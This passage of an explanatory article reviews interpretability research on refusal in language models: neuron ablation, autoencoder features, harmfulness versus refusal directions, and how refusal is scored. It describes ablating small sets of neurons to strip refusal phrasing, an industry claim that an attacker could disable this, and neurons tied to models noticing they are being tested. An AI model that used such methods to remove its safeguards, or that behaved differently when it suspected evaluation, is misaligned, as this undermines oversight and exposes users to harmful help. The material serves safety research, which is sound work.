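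Removing one unit at a time also understates the importance of units that duplicate each other. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on single-unit ablation is one possible reason studies of selectivity disagree. One of these studies found that removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. Morcos and colleagues caution that they tested selectivity for classes, and that selectivity for simpler features might give a different result.

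### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee and colleagues had attributed DPO's reduction of toxic text in GPT-2 mainly to reduced activity in neurons that promote curses and slurs. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the reduction those neurons explain in GPT-2 medium and three larger models.

In each model they took the 256 neurons whose output vectors were best aligned with a toxicity probe. They also took the subset of these neurons with at least one toxic word among the ten tokens nearest to the output vector, which contained 59 neurons in GPT-2 and only 3 in Gemma. They then set the chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations in the DPO-trained model, and scored the text the model wrote after 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic continuations.

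The paper's percentages are shares of the improvement that DPO produced. In Llama, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. Patching the 256 neurons lowered it only to 0.488, a drop of 0.008 compared with DPO's 0.255, or 3 per cent. The last column of the table is calculated the same way for a much larger selection of neurons, in four groups.

| Model | Score before DPO | Score after DPO | Neurons with toxic tokens | 256 aligned neurons | Four groups |
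|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 20% | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 2% | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.4% | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.6% | 16% | 117% |

Yang and colleagues took every neuron whose push towards toxicity fell during DPO and sorted these neurons into four groups, by whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only one group, the neurons that point towards toxicity and had positive activations. Neurons that point away from toxicity also helped reduce it, because DPO raised their activations.

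Yang and colleagues write that the four groups together match or exceed DPO. The groups exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral and fell somewhat short in Llama and Gemma. The comparison also favours the groups, because they contain more than half of the neurons in each model and leave out the rest, whose changes during DPO mostly worked against the improvement. A patch that copies only the helpful changes can easily do better than the full training. The experiment is good evidence that DPO's effect is spread very widely, but it doesn't provide a compact set of neurons to replace the toxic ones.

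The toxic labels identified neurons that mattered more than most, but far too few to explain the change in behaviour. In Llama, 256 neurons are less than 0.06 per cent of the total, so if they did account for 3 per cent of the effect, that is about fifty times their share. These models were continuing text rather than turning down requests, and refusal might be spread across fewer neurons.

### Features that detect and features that write

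A label can also mislead because it describes what the model has just read, not what it is about to write. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines a separate score for each, though it studies sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons.

An autoencoder computes its feature activations *f* from a vector *x* inside the model, then rebuilds *x* from them:

*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

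rebuilt *x* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The function σ sets most entries of *f* to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* so that the rebuilt vector stays close to the original while few features are active. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature, which resembles a neuron's output vector and can be projected onto the vocabulary in the same way.

Arad and colleagues score each feature using the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much this raises the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens as the next token. They call features with high input scores input features and those with high output scores output features.

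In one example, a feature activates on the word "primary" and its direction also promotes "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Moderate amplification produced text unrelated to the word. With stronger amplification, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if "primary" were the last word it had read. The feature's direction carries information about the input to later layers, which then predict whatever usually follows. A second feature, which promotes "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

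Few features scored high on both measures. In the two Gemma 2 models studied, input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, while most features in between scored low on both. Vocabulary projection can also mislead. For the "primary" feature, it correctly showed the word the feature represents but gave the wrong idea of what the model would write.

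Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, but that figure compares their results with those of an earlier benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered features, filtering raised the best score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (a factor of 1.2).

The distinction also applies to neurons, because a neuron has separate weights for what it responds to and what it writes, and the architecture doesn't require the two to match. Other results on features apply less well to neurons. A neuron can add or subtract its output vector, whereas a feature's activation is never negative. A feature in the residual stream may also combine the outputs of many neurons and attention heads, so suppressing it removes what all of them contributed, while ablating a neuron removes only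 one component of the model.

Comparisons of whole autoencoders show a similar gap between meaning and effect. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked autoencoders by how interpretable their features were and by how well they steered a model. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.30. If there are no ties, this means the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

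*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a case closer to refusal. It examines features that appear to represent a chatbot's disclaimers about being an AI, based on the texts that activate them most. Such disclaimers are common in refusals, so a semantic search for refusal features could well select these features. Steering with them instead gave Qwen a contemplative tone and made Gemma write as "we".

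### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

The distinction between meaning and effect suggests that some components detect a harmful request and later ones produce a refusal in response. The 2024 refusal direction can't separate these two steps because it came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the models refused most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones.

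*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by studying cases where a model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one. A chat prompt ends with a few formatting tokens after the user's last word. At the user's last word, the model's internal states grouped requests by harmfulness, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last formatting token, they grouped requests by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model was about to answer was therefore grouped with harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

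This gave the researchers a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish them, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

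The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction may simply promote words used in refusals, and "No" is one of them. When a reader of the post *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, the researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" was mainly a functional description.

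In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether detecting harm drives refusal. They used attribution to find features that affect refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, separately for seven kinds of harm. They classed features common to all seven kinds as refusal features, and those found for only some kinds as harm features. They used this rule instead of automated descriptions of the features because such descriptions can be inaccurate.

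They then suppressed the harm features, and the activity of the refusal features fell by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features a hundred times as large reduced it by only 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama. The probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama when the harm features were suppressed, and by 0.06 or less when the random features were. This supports the chain, but Yeo and colleagues chose the harm features from a pool they had already limited to features aligned with the refusal direction. These features may therefore be unusually close to refusal, and features that only recognise harm may behave differently.

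Two studies from 2026 measured where in the network the harmfulness and refusal directions separate. One of them, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27, and *HARC* found a similar structure in five model families. This separation allows a model to register harm without refusing, and some of the prompts that got past the safeguards showed this pattern. Others showed the opposite, with a strong signal along the refusal direction and none along the harmfulness direction, and the model still complied, so neither signal alone reliably predicts what the model will do.

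In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages that reasons in writing before it answers. In the middle layers, the harmfulness direction was nearly the same in all six languages they tested. When the model refused, its residual stream changed, and the change grew much larger towards the last layers. This change was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction throughout, with cosines of at most 0.10.

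Adding the harmfulness direction for a single pass through the model raised the score of refusal tokens for about two layers before the effect faded. Adding it at every step of the answer turned 65 per cent of the model's harmful answers into refusals, compared with about 13 per cent for a random direction of the same size. The refusal direction worked at most once in five attempts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that in this model the harmfulness direction gives more control over refusal than the refusal direction does.

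Later layers can still affect whether a model refuses after its activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied models that select which layers to run for each token. A probe at layer 16 scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95 per cent of the time, but changing one later layer choice could reverse whether the model refused.

If this chain is right, a neuron that detects harm can be essential to refusal even if its output vector has almost no component along the refusal direction. The product *a* × (*o* · *r*) measures only the neuron's direct contribution along that direction, so it would rank such a neuron near the bottom. In the toy model, neuron A wrote almost entirely along the danger axis, and silencing it changed nothing. But the toy model has no later layers. In a real model, a later neuron could respond to the danger axis by writing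 along the refusal direction, and silencing A might then prevent the refusal.

### Models that don't fit the chain

How harm features affect refusal varies between models. Yeo and colleagues found that suppressing the harm features for one kind of request in Llama mostly failed to stop refusals, although it halved the activity of the refusal features. Suppressing them worked better in Gemma, where harm features were also active on the final formatting tokens, so they may influence refusal directly as well as through the refusal features.

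Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of their analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A late block again produced the refusal and attention again opposed it, but Kompella and Mahajan describe the perpendicular geometry as specific to each model. They couldn't test whether Qwen's refusals also develop during an answer, because this version doesn't write out its reasoning.

The kind of harm that a model's refusals respond to also varies. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, took 42 matched pairs of requests to OLMo-3 and copied larger and larger parts of the model's representation of moral content from one request in each pair to the other. Copying more of it changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at about what copying a single harmfulness direction achieved. About three quarters of what refusal depended on lay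 outside the moral representation. A neuron that responds to questions of right and wrong would therefore be a poor candidate for a refusal neuron in OLMo-3.

A neuron's meaning might be a good guide to its effect on refusal in Llama, where refusal responded to moral content more broadly. The result for Qwen was unclear. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, refusal depended on harmfulness, but the model's written reasoning could also cause or prevent a refusal. Only the OLMo-3 experiment was a full causal test, so these differences between models are tentative.

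Reblitz-Richardson also found that OLMo-3's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. That fits Herring and colleagues' finding that base models contain neurons that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without controlling refusal.

### Neurons for noticing a test

A neuron can also affect refusal when its label is about something else. Reasoning models sometimes remark, in the reasoning they write before an answer, that a prompt looks like a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues searched for the neurons behind these remarks. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences containing such a remark with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning, then divided the difference by the spread of the neuron's activations so that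 neurons with large activations would not dominate the ranking. Only 3 of the 147 sentences they used for QwQ-32B explicitly mentioned refusing, so they were not simply searching for refusal neurons.

Holding the top 5,000 neurons at their average values from the rest of the reasoning almost eliminated the remarks. They had appeared in 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of answers, depending on the model and benchmark, and then appeared in at most 1.4 per cent. QwQ-32B also refused less often as the researchers held more neurons fixed.

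One possible explanation is that the model behaves more cautiously after writing that it is being tested. To check this, Feng and colleagues looked only at questions where the model didn't write this, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed still reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent. Holding random neurons in the same layers fixed reduced refusals only to 54.5 per cent.

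Many of the chosen neurons' output vectors were aligned with refusal directions. One neuron promoted "test" and "testing", another "refuse" and "avoid", and a third both "test" and "careful". To measure how much this alignment mattered, the researchers removed the refusal direction from the change that the intervention makes to each layer's output, using the same projection that removes it from the residual stream. This left each layer's contribution along the refusal direction unchanged and kept the rest of the intervention's effect on the output. The remarks remained rare, and about half of the lost refusals came back.

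In QwQ-32B, the only model they analysed this way, Feng and colleagues attribute 48 to 57 per cent of the fall in refusals to the neurons' output vectors pushing along the refusal direction. The loss of the model's remarks about being tested explains another 4 to 10 per cent, though this share could be zero given the uncertainty. The remaining 39 to 47 per cent could come from a weaker unspoken awareness of being tested or from other changes inside the model.

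When only 1,000 neurons were held fixed, remarks about being tested became much rarer, but refusal hardly changed. The highest-ranked neurons may therefore be more specific to noticing a test, though the intervention may also have been too small to affect refusal. An evaluator who silences thousands of these neurons to see how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test would also remove some of its ordinary tendency to refuse, and would therefore underestimate how safe the model is in use.

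### Inferring an effect from a label, and a label from an effect

The texts that activate a neuron help predict when it will be active, and the tokens its output vector promotes help predict what it will add to the residual stream. Both kinds of label are therefore useful for listing candidate neurons, but neither is enough to establish that refusal depends on a neuron.

Inferring a neuron's meaning from its effect is at least as risky as the reverse. If silencing a neuron weakens refusal, the neuron might help the model recognise harm, write refusals, notice that it is being tested or produce fluent text of any kind. Asking the model whether the request is harmful, with the neuron still silenced, can narrow this down. If the model no longer judges the request harmful, the neuron probably contributes to recognising harm. If its judgement stays the same and only the refusal disappears, the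 neuron probably acts after harm has been recognised.

Some effects may have no short label, such as those of Chen and colleagues' safety neurons that promote food words. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature can have a consistent causal role without promoting the same tokens in every context, so a component may have a systematic function even if the list of tokens it promotes is uninformative.

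Even when a feature's label and its effect agree, they may not describe what the model normally does. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined an autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active when a question concerns a person or thing the model doesn't know. Strongly amplifying the feature makes the model decline to answer, as its label suggests. But when they set it to values it takes on ordinary prompts, the model hardly declined any more often. Copying its value from a question about something unknown into a matching question about something known also reproduced only a small part of the difference in the model's behaviour between the two questions. Amplification had pushed the feature far beyond its natural range, where it may act through routes the model doesn't ordinarily use. The refusal direction did have an effect at natural values, so the test could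 detect one.

Che and Li also tested directions in the residual stream that separate known from unknown subjects. In Llama, copying in the value for an unknown subject made the model decline more often, but removing that value from questions about unknown subjects had little effect. In Gemma, removing the value had the stronger effect, and copying it in had little. Although the two directions have the same label, the one in Llama is closer to being sufficient for declining, and the one in Gemma is closer to being necessary.

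## Does silencing neurons change the decision to refuse or only its wording?

When Herring and colleagues silenced their chosen neurons, refusals fell much further than harmful answers rose. Some of the altered models may still have withheld help and just stopped saying "I can't". To tell whether a neuron contributes to the decision or only to its wording, a study needs a measure of refusal that separates the two, and several common measures don't.

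### One question, five answers

Suppose a book club has trained its chatbot not to give away the endings of mystery novels. A member asks who the murderer is in a novel where the gardener did it. The table shows how four measures might score five possible answers.

| Answer | Stock phrases | Judge model | Harmfulness score | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't give away the ending." | refused | refused | 0 | high |
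| "Giving away the ending would spoil the book for others." | complied | refused | 0 | low |
| "I'm sorry to spoil it, but it was the gardener." | refused | complied | 1 | high |
| "Somebody the detective meets in the first chapter." | complied | complied | 0.5 | low |
| "book book book book" | complied | unclear | 0 | low |

If silencing some neurons replaces the apology with the remark about spoiling the book, the member still doesn't learn who did it. A count of stock phrases would show refusals falling from 100 per cent to zero, but the refusal rate measured by a judge model would not change.

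*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a harmfulness score because an answer can lack an explicit refusal and still contain nothing useful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) spells out the formula. A language model decides whether the answer refuses (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling those two ratings to run from 0 to 1,

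score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

In the book club example, the score measures how fully the chatbot gives away the ending. The hint about the first chapter might get 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. These convert to 0.25 and 0.75, which gives a score of 0.5.

The refusal margin compares possible opening words before the model has written anything. It is high for both answers that begin with "I'm", even though one of them goes on to name the gardener.

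Searching for stock phrases can be an unreliable way to detect refusals, even in unaltered models. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a list of 31 phrases against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. Of the answers the list marked as refusals, 93 per cent were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase list caught only 36 per cent of refusals, compared with 84 per cent for a trained safety classifier. Phrase matching did better in Joad and colleagues' tests, agreeing with the human consensus on 90 per cent of answers, compared with 96 per cent for a classifier.

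The accuracy of phrase matching probably depends on how formulaic a model's refusals are, which silencing neurons can change. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that agreement between phrase matching and a classifier fell from 0.73 to 0.40 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) after researchers altered models to refuse less. The two kinds of measure can disagree much more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of answers in which 96.0 per cent count as compliant by keywords and 2.7 per cent by a judge scoring harmfulness.

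Comparisons with base models have a similar problem. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that base models don't reliably produce the stock phrases, which may be one reason Herring and colleagues' base models appeared to refuse so rarely.

Judge models avoid the dependence on phrasing, but they follow written rules that differ between papers. Under the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), an answer that stays on topic but omits the usable details counts as a refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half of one. The hint about the first chapter could therefore count as a refusal, half a refusal or compliance.

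Models can decline a request without apologising. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split training examples of refusals into a stock statement ("I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained base models on one part or both. Llama-3.1-8B trained only on rationales complied with 2 and 6 per cent of the harmful requests in two tests, compared with 2 per cent in both when the training answers also included the statement. Checking its answers against a list of stock apologies would have misclassified much of the rationale-only model's safe behaviour as compliance.

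The model trained only on rationales was also better at recognising harmless requests. In one test of harmless requests that look dangerous, it answered 71 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the model trained on both rationales and the stock statement. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the first model gave instructions, while the second apologised and declined. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock statement encourages models to react to superficial features of a request.

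### Scoring neurons with two passes

The refusal margin is the basis of *Perturbation Probing*, an April 2026 paper by Liu, Li and Wu of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They calculate the margin from the average scores of several openers of each kind, such as "Sorry" and "Sure". Each token's score is an inner product with the model's final vector, so the margin is too:

margin = *d* · (final vector) + a constant

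Here *d* is the average output-matrix vector of the refusal openers minus that of the compliance openers. A neuron with output vector *o* has a direct effect on the margin proportional to *o* · *d*, a product that depends only on the model's weights.

To find out which neurons respond to the dangerous part of a prompt, they run the model once on the prompt and once on a copy with slightly misspelt key words. A person can still read the copy, but the misspelling breaks the words into different tokens and makes the model less likely to recognise them. Each neuron's score is then

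importance = (*o* · *d*) × (activation on the copy − activation on the original)

In the toy model described earlier, let *d* be the refusal direction, and suppose the misspelling lowers both neurons' activations to their values on the harmless prompt. Neuron A scores 0.05 × (0 − 4) = −0.2 and neuron B scores 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.4. B ranks higher, although its activation changes only an eighth as much. The method combines several prompts by taking the root mean square of these products, so the final ranking ignores their sign.

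The ranking needs no gradients, and the whole procedure takes less than ten minutes for a four-billion-parameter model on one GPU. In exchange for this speed, the score measures only direct effects on opening words, so the search is more likely to find neurons that affect a refusal's wording than neurons that detect harm and act through later layers.

### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Liu, Li and Wu used 16 harmful prompts to select 50 of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 neurons. Most of the selected neurons are in the last fifth of the network. Twenty-two of the 50 have output vectors that point towards refusal. The output vectors of the other 28 point towards compliance, so these neurons can directly suppress compliance only when their activations are negative.

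| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Silence the 50 neurons | margin falls by 64% |
| Silence 50 random neurons in the same layers | margin changes by 0.2% |
| Silence 50 random neurons in early layers | margin changes by 0.7% |
| Copy the 50 activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones | 89.5% of the difference in margin; all 6 harmless prompts refused |
| Restore the 50 original activations on misspelt prompts | 107.7% of the lost margin returns |

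These results are strong evidence that the 50 neurons, as a group, control much of the margin. Silencing them also cut the margin by 57 per cent on 200 new prompts from HarmBench. Selecting from two random halves of the prompts gave lists that shared 47 of their 50 neurons.

The size of the group is less certain. Silencing the ten highest-ranked neurons reduced the margin by 56 per cent in a comparison with gradient methods but by only 1.8 per cent on the HarmBench prompts. The list also depends on the words used to define the margin. With an entirely different refusal opener, only 30 per cent of the neurons stayed on the list, as one would expect if many of the listed neurons promote particular words.

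The margin fell by 39 per cent in two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and did not fall in a third, Gemma-2-9B. Across 13 models, Liu, Li and Wu could predict much of the variation between models from how strongly the last layer pushes along *d*, relative to what is already in the residual stream. In the two Llama models they tested, removing the neurons found by gradient-based methods reduced the margin more.

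### From apologies to warnings

Liu, Li and Wu next silenced the 50 neurons and had Qwen3-4B respond to 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection. The response format changed on 80 per cent of them. In 296 cases (57 per cent), a formulaic refusal became a warning about harm. Another 96 responses (18 per cent) became unclear, and only 3 counted as compliance, all with disclaimers.

The intact model answered a request for a hacking tutorial by apologizing that it was unable to assist, then adding that hacking is illegal and unethical. The altered model left out the apology, began with the statement about hacking, and went on to the legal consequences. This closely resembles the book club's chatbot saying that the ending would spoil the book.

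Even two lists of stock phrases could lead to different classifications of that answer. The list in *SafeSteer* (2026) contains "illegal" and "unethical", so the warning would make the answer count as a refusal. The same answer would count as compliance under a list containing only apologies and statements of inability.

An experiment on agreeing with users shows even more clearly that the opening of a response can contradict the rest of it. Liu, Li and Wu prompted a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, to confirm that the capital of France is London. The intact model answered no and named Paris. With ten neurons silenced, its response began "Yes, that is correct" but then gave London as the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris as the capital of France. A measure based on the first word would count this as agreement with the false claim, even though the response included the correct fact.

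From these and larger ablations, Liu, Li and Wu describe three layers of safety behaviour. The most fragile is the formulaic refusal, which breaks when the 50 neurons are silenced. The second is a tendency to warn about harm, which persisted when 500 neurons were silenced. The third is factual argument against harmful premises, which they call indestructible under every condition they tested. They attribute the last two to knowledge from pretraining, carried by attention and the residual stream. That is a reasonable guess, but they silenced only MLP neurons, so the experiments don't show where the more robust behaviour comes from or whether it would survive other damage.

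Palo Alto Networks' own summary is less careful. Its threat research team, Unit 42, writes that refusal is located in "a thin template layer" that an attacker could disable, and recommends the company's filters as added protection. The summary doesn't mention that the altered model almost never gave harmful help.

### A partly separate group for suicide

When Liu, Li and Wu repeated the search with prompts about suicide, 66 per cent of the top 50 neurons were the same. The neuron that ranked first for harmful requests in general was not among the top 500 for suicide.

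They also report that silencing the general neurons improved the model's responses to 7 of 17 prompts about suicide, moving them from "unclear" to "refused". In their example, the intact model said "I am unable to provide" the information, and the altered model said "I cannot provide" it. Both answers decline, so the different labels reflect their wording. The result supports the idea that the wording of refusals about suicide depends on partly different neurons, but it is not good evidence that those refusals became safer. When another prompt asked the model to glorify suicide, the intact model refused, but the altered model began a short story.

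### Twelve flips in fourteen, three in 520

Another experiment in the same paper seems to contradict the claim that ablation mostly changes the template. Qwen3-4B refused 14 of the 16 prompts used to find the neurons. With the 50 neurons silenced, it reportedly complied with 12 of those 14, or 86 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent of the AdvBench prompts. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Choosing the neurons on those 16 prompts doesn't fully explain it either, because the margin fell almost as far on new prompts.

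The most likely explanation is that the two experiments used different definitions of compliance. The 14 answers were only 60 tokens long, roughly 45 words, and the paper doesn't mention a separate category for warnings in that test. If every AdvBench answer that moved from refusal to another category counted as compliance, the total would be 296 + 96 + 3 = 395, or 76 per cent, which is close to 12 in 14.

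The results for Llama-3.2-3B support the same conclusion. Silencing 1,000 neurons turned all 12 of its refusals into answers that were counted as compliance, but about half of the answers were degraded, with words running together. A measure that required useful help would probably have excluded many of the degraded answers.

Liu, Li and Wu also chose neurons separately for each of the first four tokens of "I can't provide". The four lists hardly overlapped. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the neurons on one list produced 14 answers out of 16 that were labeled compliant, but silencing those on all four lists together produced only one. The neurons may interact in some unexpected way, or the label may depend heavily on small changes in wording.

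The AdvBench result is the better guide to how much harmful help the altered model gives, because it covers far more prompts and separates warnings from compliance. Its main weakness is the 96 unclear answers. Some began an article or story of the kind requested before abandoning it, and Liu, Li and Wu find this category more concerning than the warnings. If all 96 had ended in real help, which is an extreme assumption, the compliance rate would be 19 per cent instead of 0.6, but most of the change would still have been in wording.

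The claim that deeper safety behaviour is indestructible is harder to assess. Silencing 1,000 neurons in Qwen3-4B flipped all 14 refusals, but without the full answers we cannot tell whether they contained help, warnings or damaged text.

### Finding refusal neurons in vision-language models

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues examined both the wording of refusals and the decision to refuse. They studied ten vision-language models (VLMs), which process images as well as text, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In the paper, a "neuron" is a single number in an MLP's gate, up or output part, or in the output of attention.

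To screen the candidates, they kept only harmful queries that the model had refused and safe queries that it had answered. They wanted to find neurons related to refusing instead of neurons that respond to dangerous topics. But harmfulness and refusal always occur together in these queries, so this step can't distinguish the two any better than the comparison behind the 2024 refusal direction.

A linear probe and each neuron's difference in activity then reduced the candidates to about 2,000 per model, and the 500 strongest went on to the patching test described earlier, which sets a neuron to its average on safe queries. Over 250 harmful queries, the researchers measured the drop in the total probability of tokens that begin any of 17 stock refusals, and scored each neuron against the controls:

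*Z* = (neuron's average drop − controls' average drop) / standard deviation among controls

The threshold for accepting a neuron includes a correction for testing hundreds of candidates. Using a threshold is better than keeping a fixed share of a ranking because the search can accept no neurons if none pass. However, the search still selects neurons by their effect on opening words, as perturbation probing does.

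A neuron may have little effect while others do the same job. To find such backup neurons, Li, Zhang and colleagues fixed the accepted neurons at their safe averages and repeated the entire search on the altered model, for three rounds in total. The successive rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 50, 55 and 25 in the version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38 to 78 per cent of each model's final total.

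Stopping after one round would have missed many neurons that the method can find, but the later ones may not all be backups. Each round tests at most 500 candidates, and removing the accepted neurons from the pool makes room for others that may have narrowly missed the cut. A neuron near the statistical threshold could also fail in one round and pass in the next. To show that a neuron is a backup, researchers would have to measure its effect before and after silencing the others and find that the effect had grown.

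The search found between 48 and 130 text safety neurons per model, 88 on average. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by 9 to 33 percentage points on queries from the same datasets and by 2 to 21 points on Do-Not-Answer, a separate set of 200 questions. General performance changed little. Perplexity rose by at most 7.4 per cent, and accuracy on MMLU changed by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

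The same search on images found far less. Li, Zhang and colleagues paired every image with the same neutral request, to list the steps of the activity shown, so that only the picture could be harmful. They found at most nine neurons in any model and none in two models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing the one neuron they found cut refusals by 40 points on similar images but had no effect on a different set of images. They suggest that such neurons respond to surface features of the images used in the search. A large effect on one dataset therefore does not guarantee that a neuron has a general role in refusal.

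### Lost phrases and lost refusals

For each model, Li, Zhang and colleagues scored the effect of silencing the text neurons in two ways and calculated

ratio = fall in refusals according to the judge / fall according to stock phrases

The judge counts an answer as a refusal if it only warns about harm or avoids the request. A ratio near 0 therefore means the model mostly lost its stock phrases, and a ratio near 1 suggests it also changed its decisions. The table shows seven of the ten models. Its last column comes from a second test of 472 harmful requests, chosen because at least eight of the ten models refused them.

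| Model | Fall by phrases, in points | Fall by judge, in points | Ratio, Do-Not-Answer | Ratio, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 | 21.0 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.5 | 15.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 16.5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 17.0 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 28.0 | 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
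| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

With neurons silenced, Qwen3-VL-32B gave 56 fewer answers containing a stock phrase on the 200 Do-Not-Answer questions, but only 9 fewer that the judge considered refusals. Counting phrases would therefore overstate the effect on the model's decisions about sixfold. But in Qwen3-VL-2B, nearly all of the change was in the decision. Silencing its text neurons lowered its refusal rate on the second set of requests, averaged over eight kinds of accompanying image, by 87 points from 93 per cent.

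So silencing neurons selected by the same procedure can change mostly the wording in one model and the decision in another. The effect also depends on the type of request. Gemma-4-31B's ratio was almost as low as possible on Do-Not-Answer but near 1 on the second test. The low ratio is imprecise because it is based on a net change of only four answers, but the judged fall in refusals was still far smaller than the fall in stock phrases.

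Ratios above 1 mean the judge found more lost refusals than the phrase list did. Some answers may have apologised and then helped. The list of 17 patterns is also broad and includes "I do not", which can easily occur in a helpful answer.

The ratio compares two totals, so it can hide changes in individual answers. If ten answers lost their apology but still declined, and ten others kept an apology but started to help, the ratio would be 1. Reporting how each answer changed on both measures would avoid this. Li, Zhang and colleagues were right to use the judge for their main results on silenced neurons, and the table gives good reason to distrust earlier studies that relied on stock phrases alone.

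### When a broken model looks unsafe

Silencing a handful of neurons is sometimes enough to leave a model unable to write sentences, including refusals. A test that counts refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" will record the broken output as compliance, so general damage to language can look like a loss of safety.

In October 2025, Qin, Yu and colleagues reported such collapses across 21 language models in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activity changed, and silenced them one after another, starting from the top. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the answer to a question about France's capital was 0.74 after they silenced one unit, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after three. Llama-3-8B-Instruct collapsed after five, and its perplexity rose from about 11 to more than a million.

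Vision-language models can be just as fragile. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) silenced units in order of importance while two of these models described photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B collapsed after four or five units, depending on the part of the MLP, and then produced empty answers or repeated characters. InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, withstood the silencing of about a thousand units or more.

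Silencing the first four units in LLaVA gradually made its descriptions match the photographs less well and introduced stray words, but perplexity stayed stable. Silencing the fifth unit raised perplexity several thousandfold. A perplexity check can therefore miss deterioration in a model's answers.

Lu and colleagues also silenced the same number of random units, with negligible effect. The chosen units were necessary for producing text of any kind, but in a study of refusal, this contrast with random units would look like proof that they were safety neurons.

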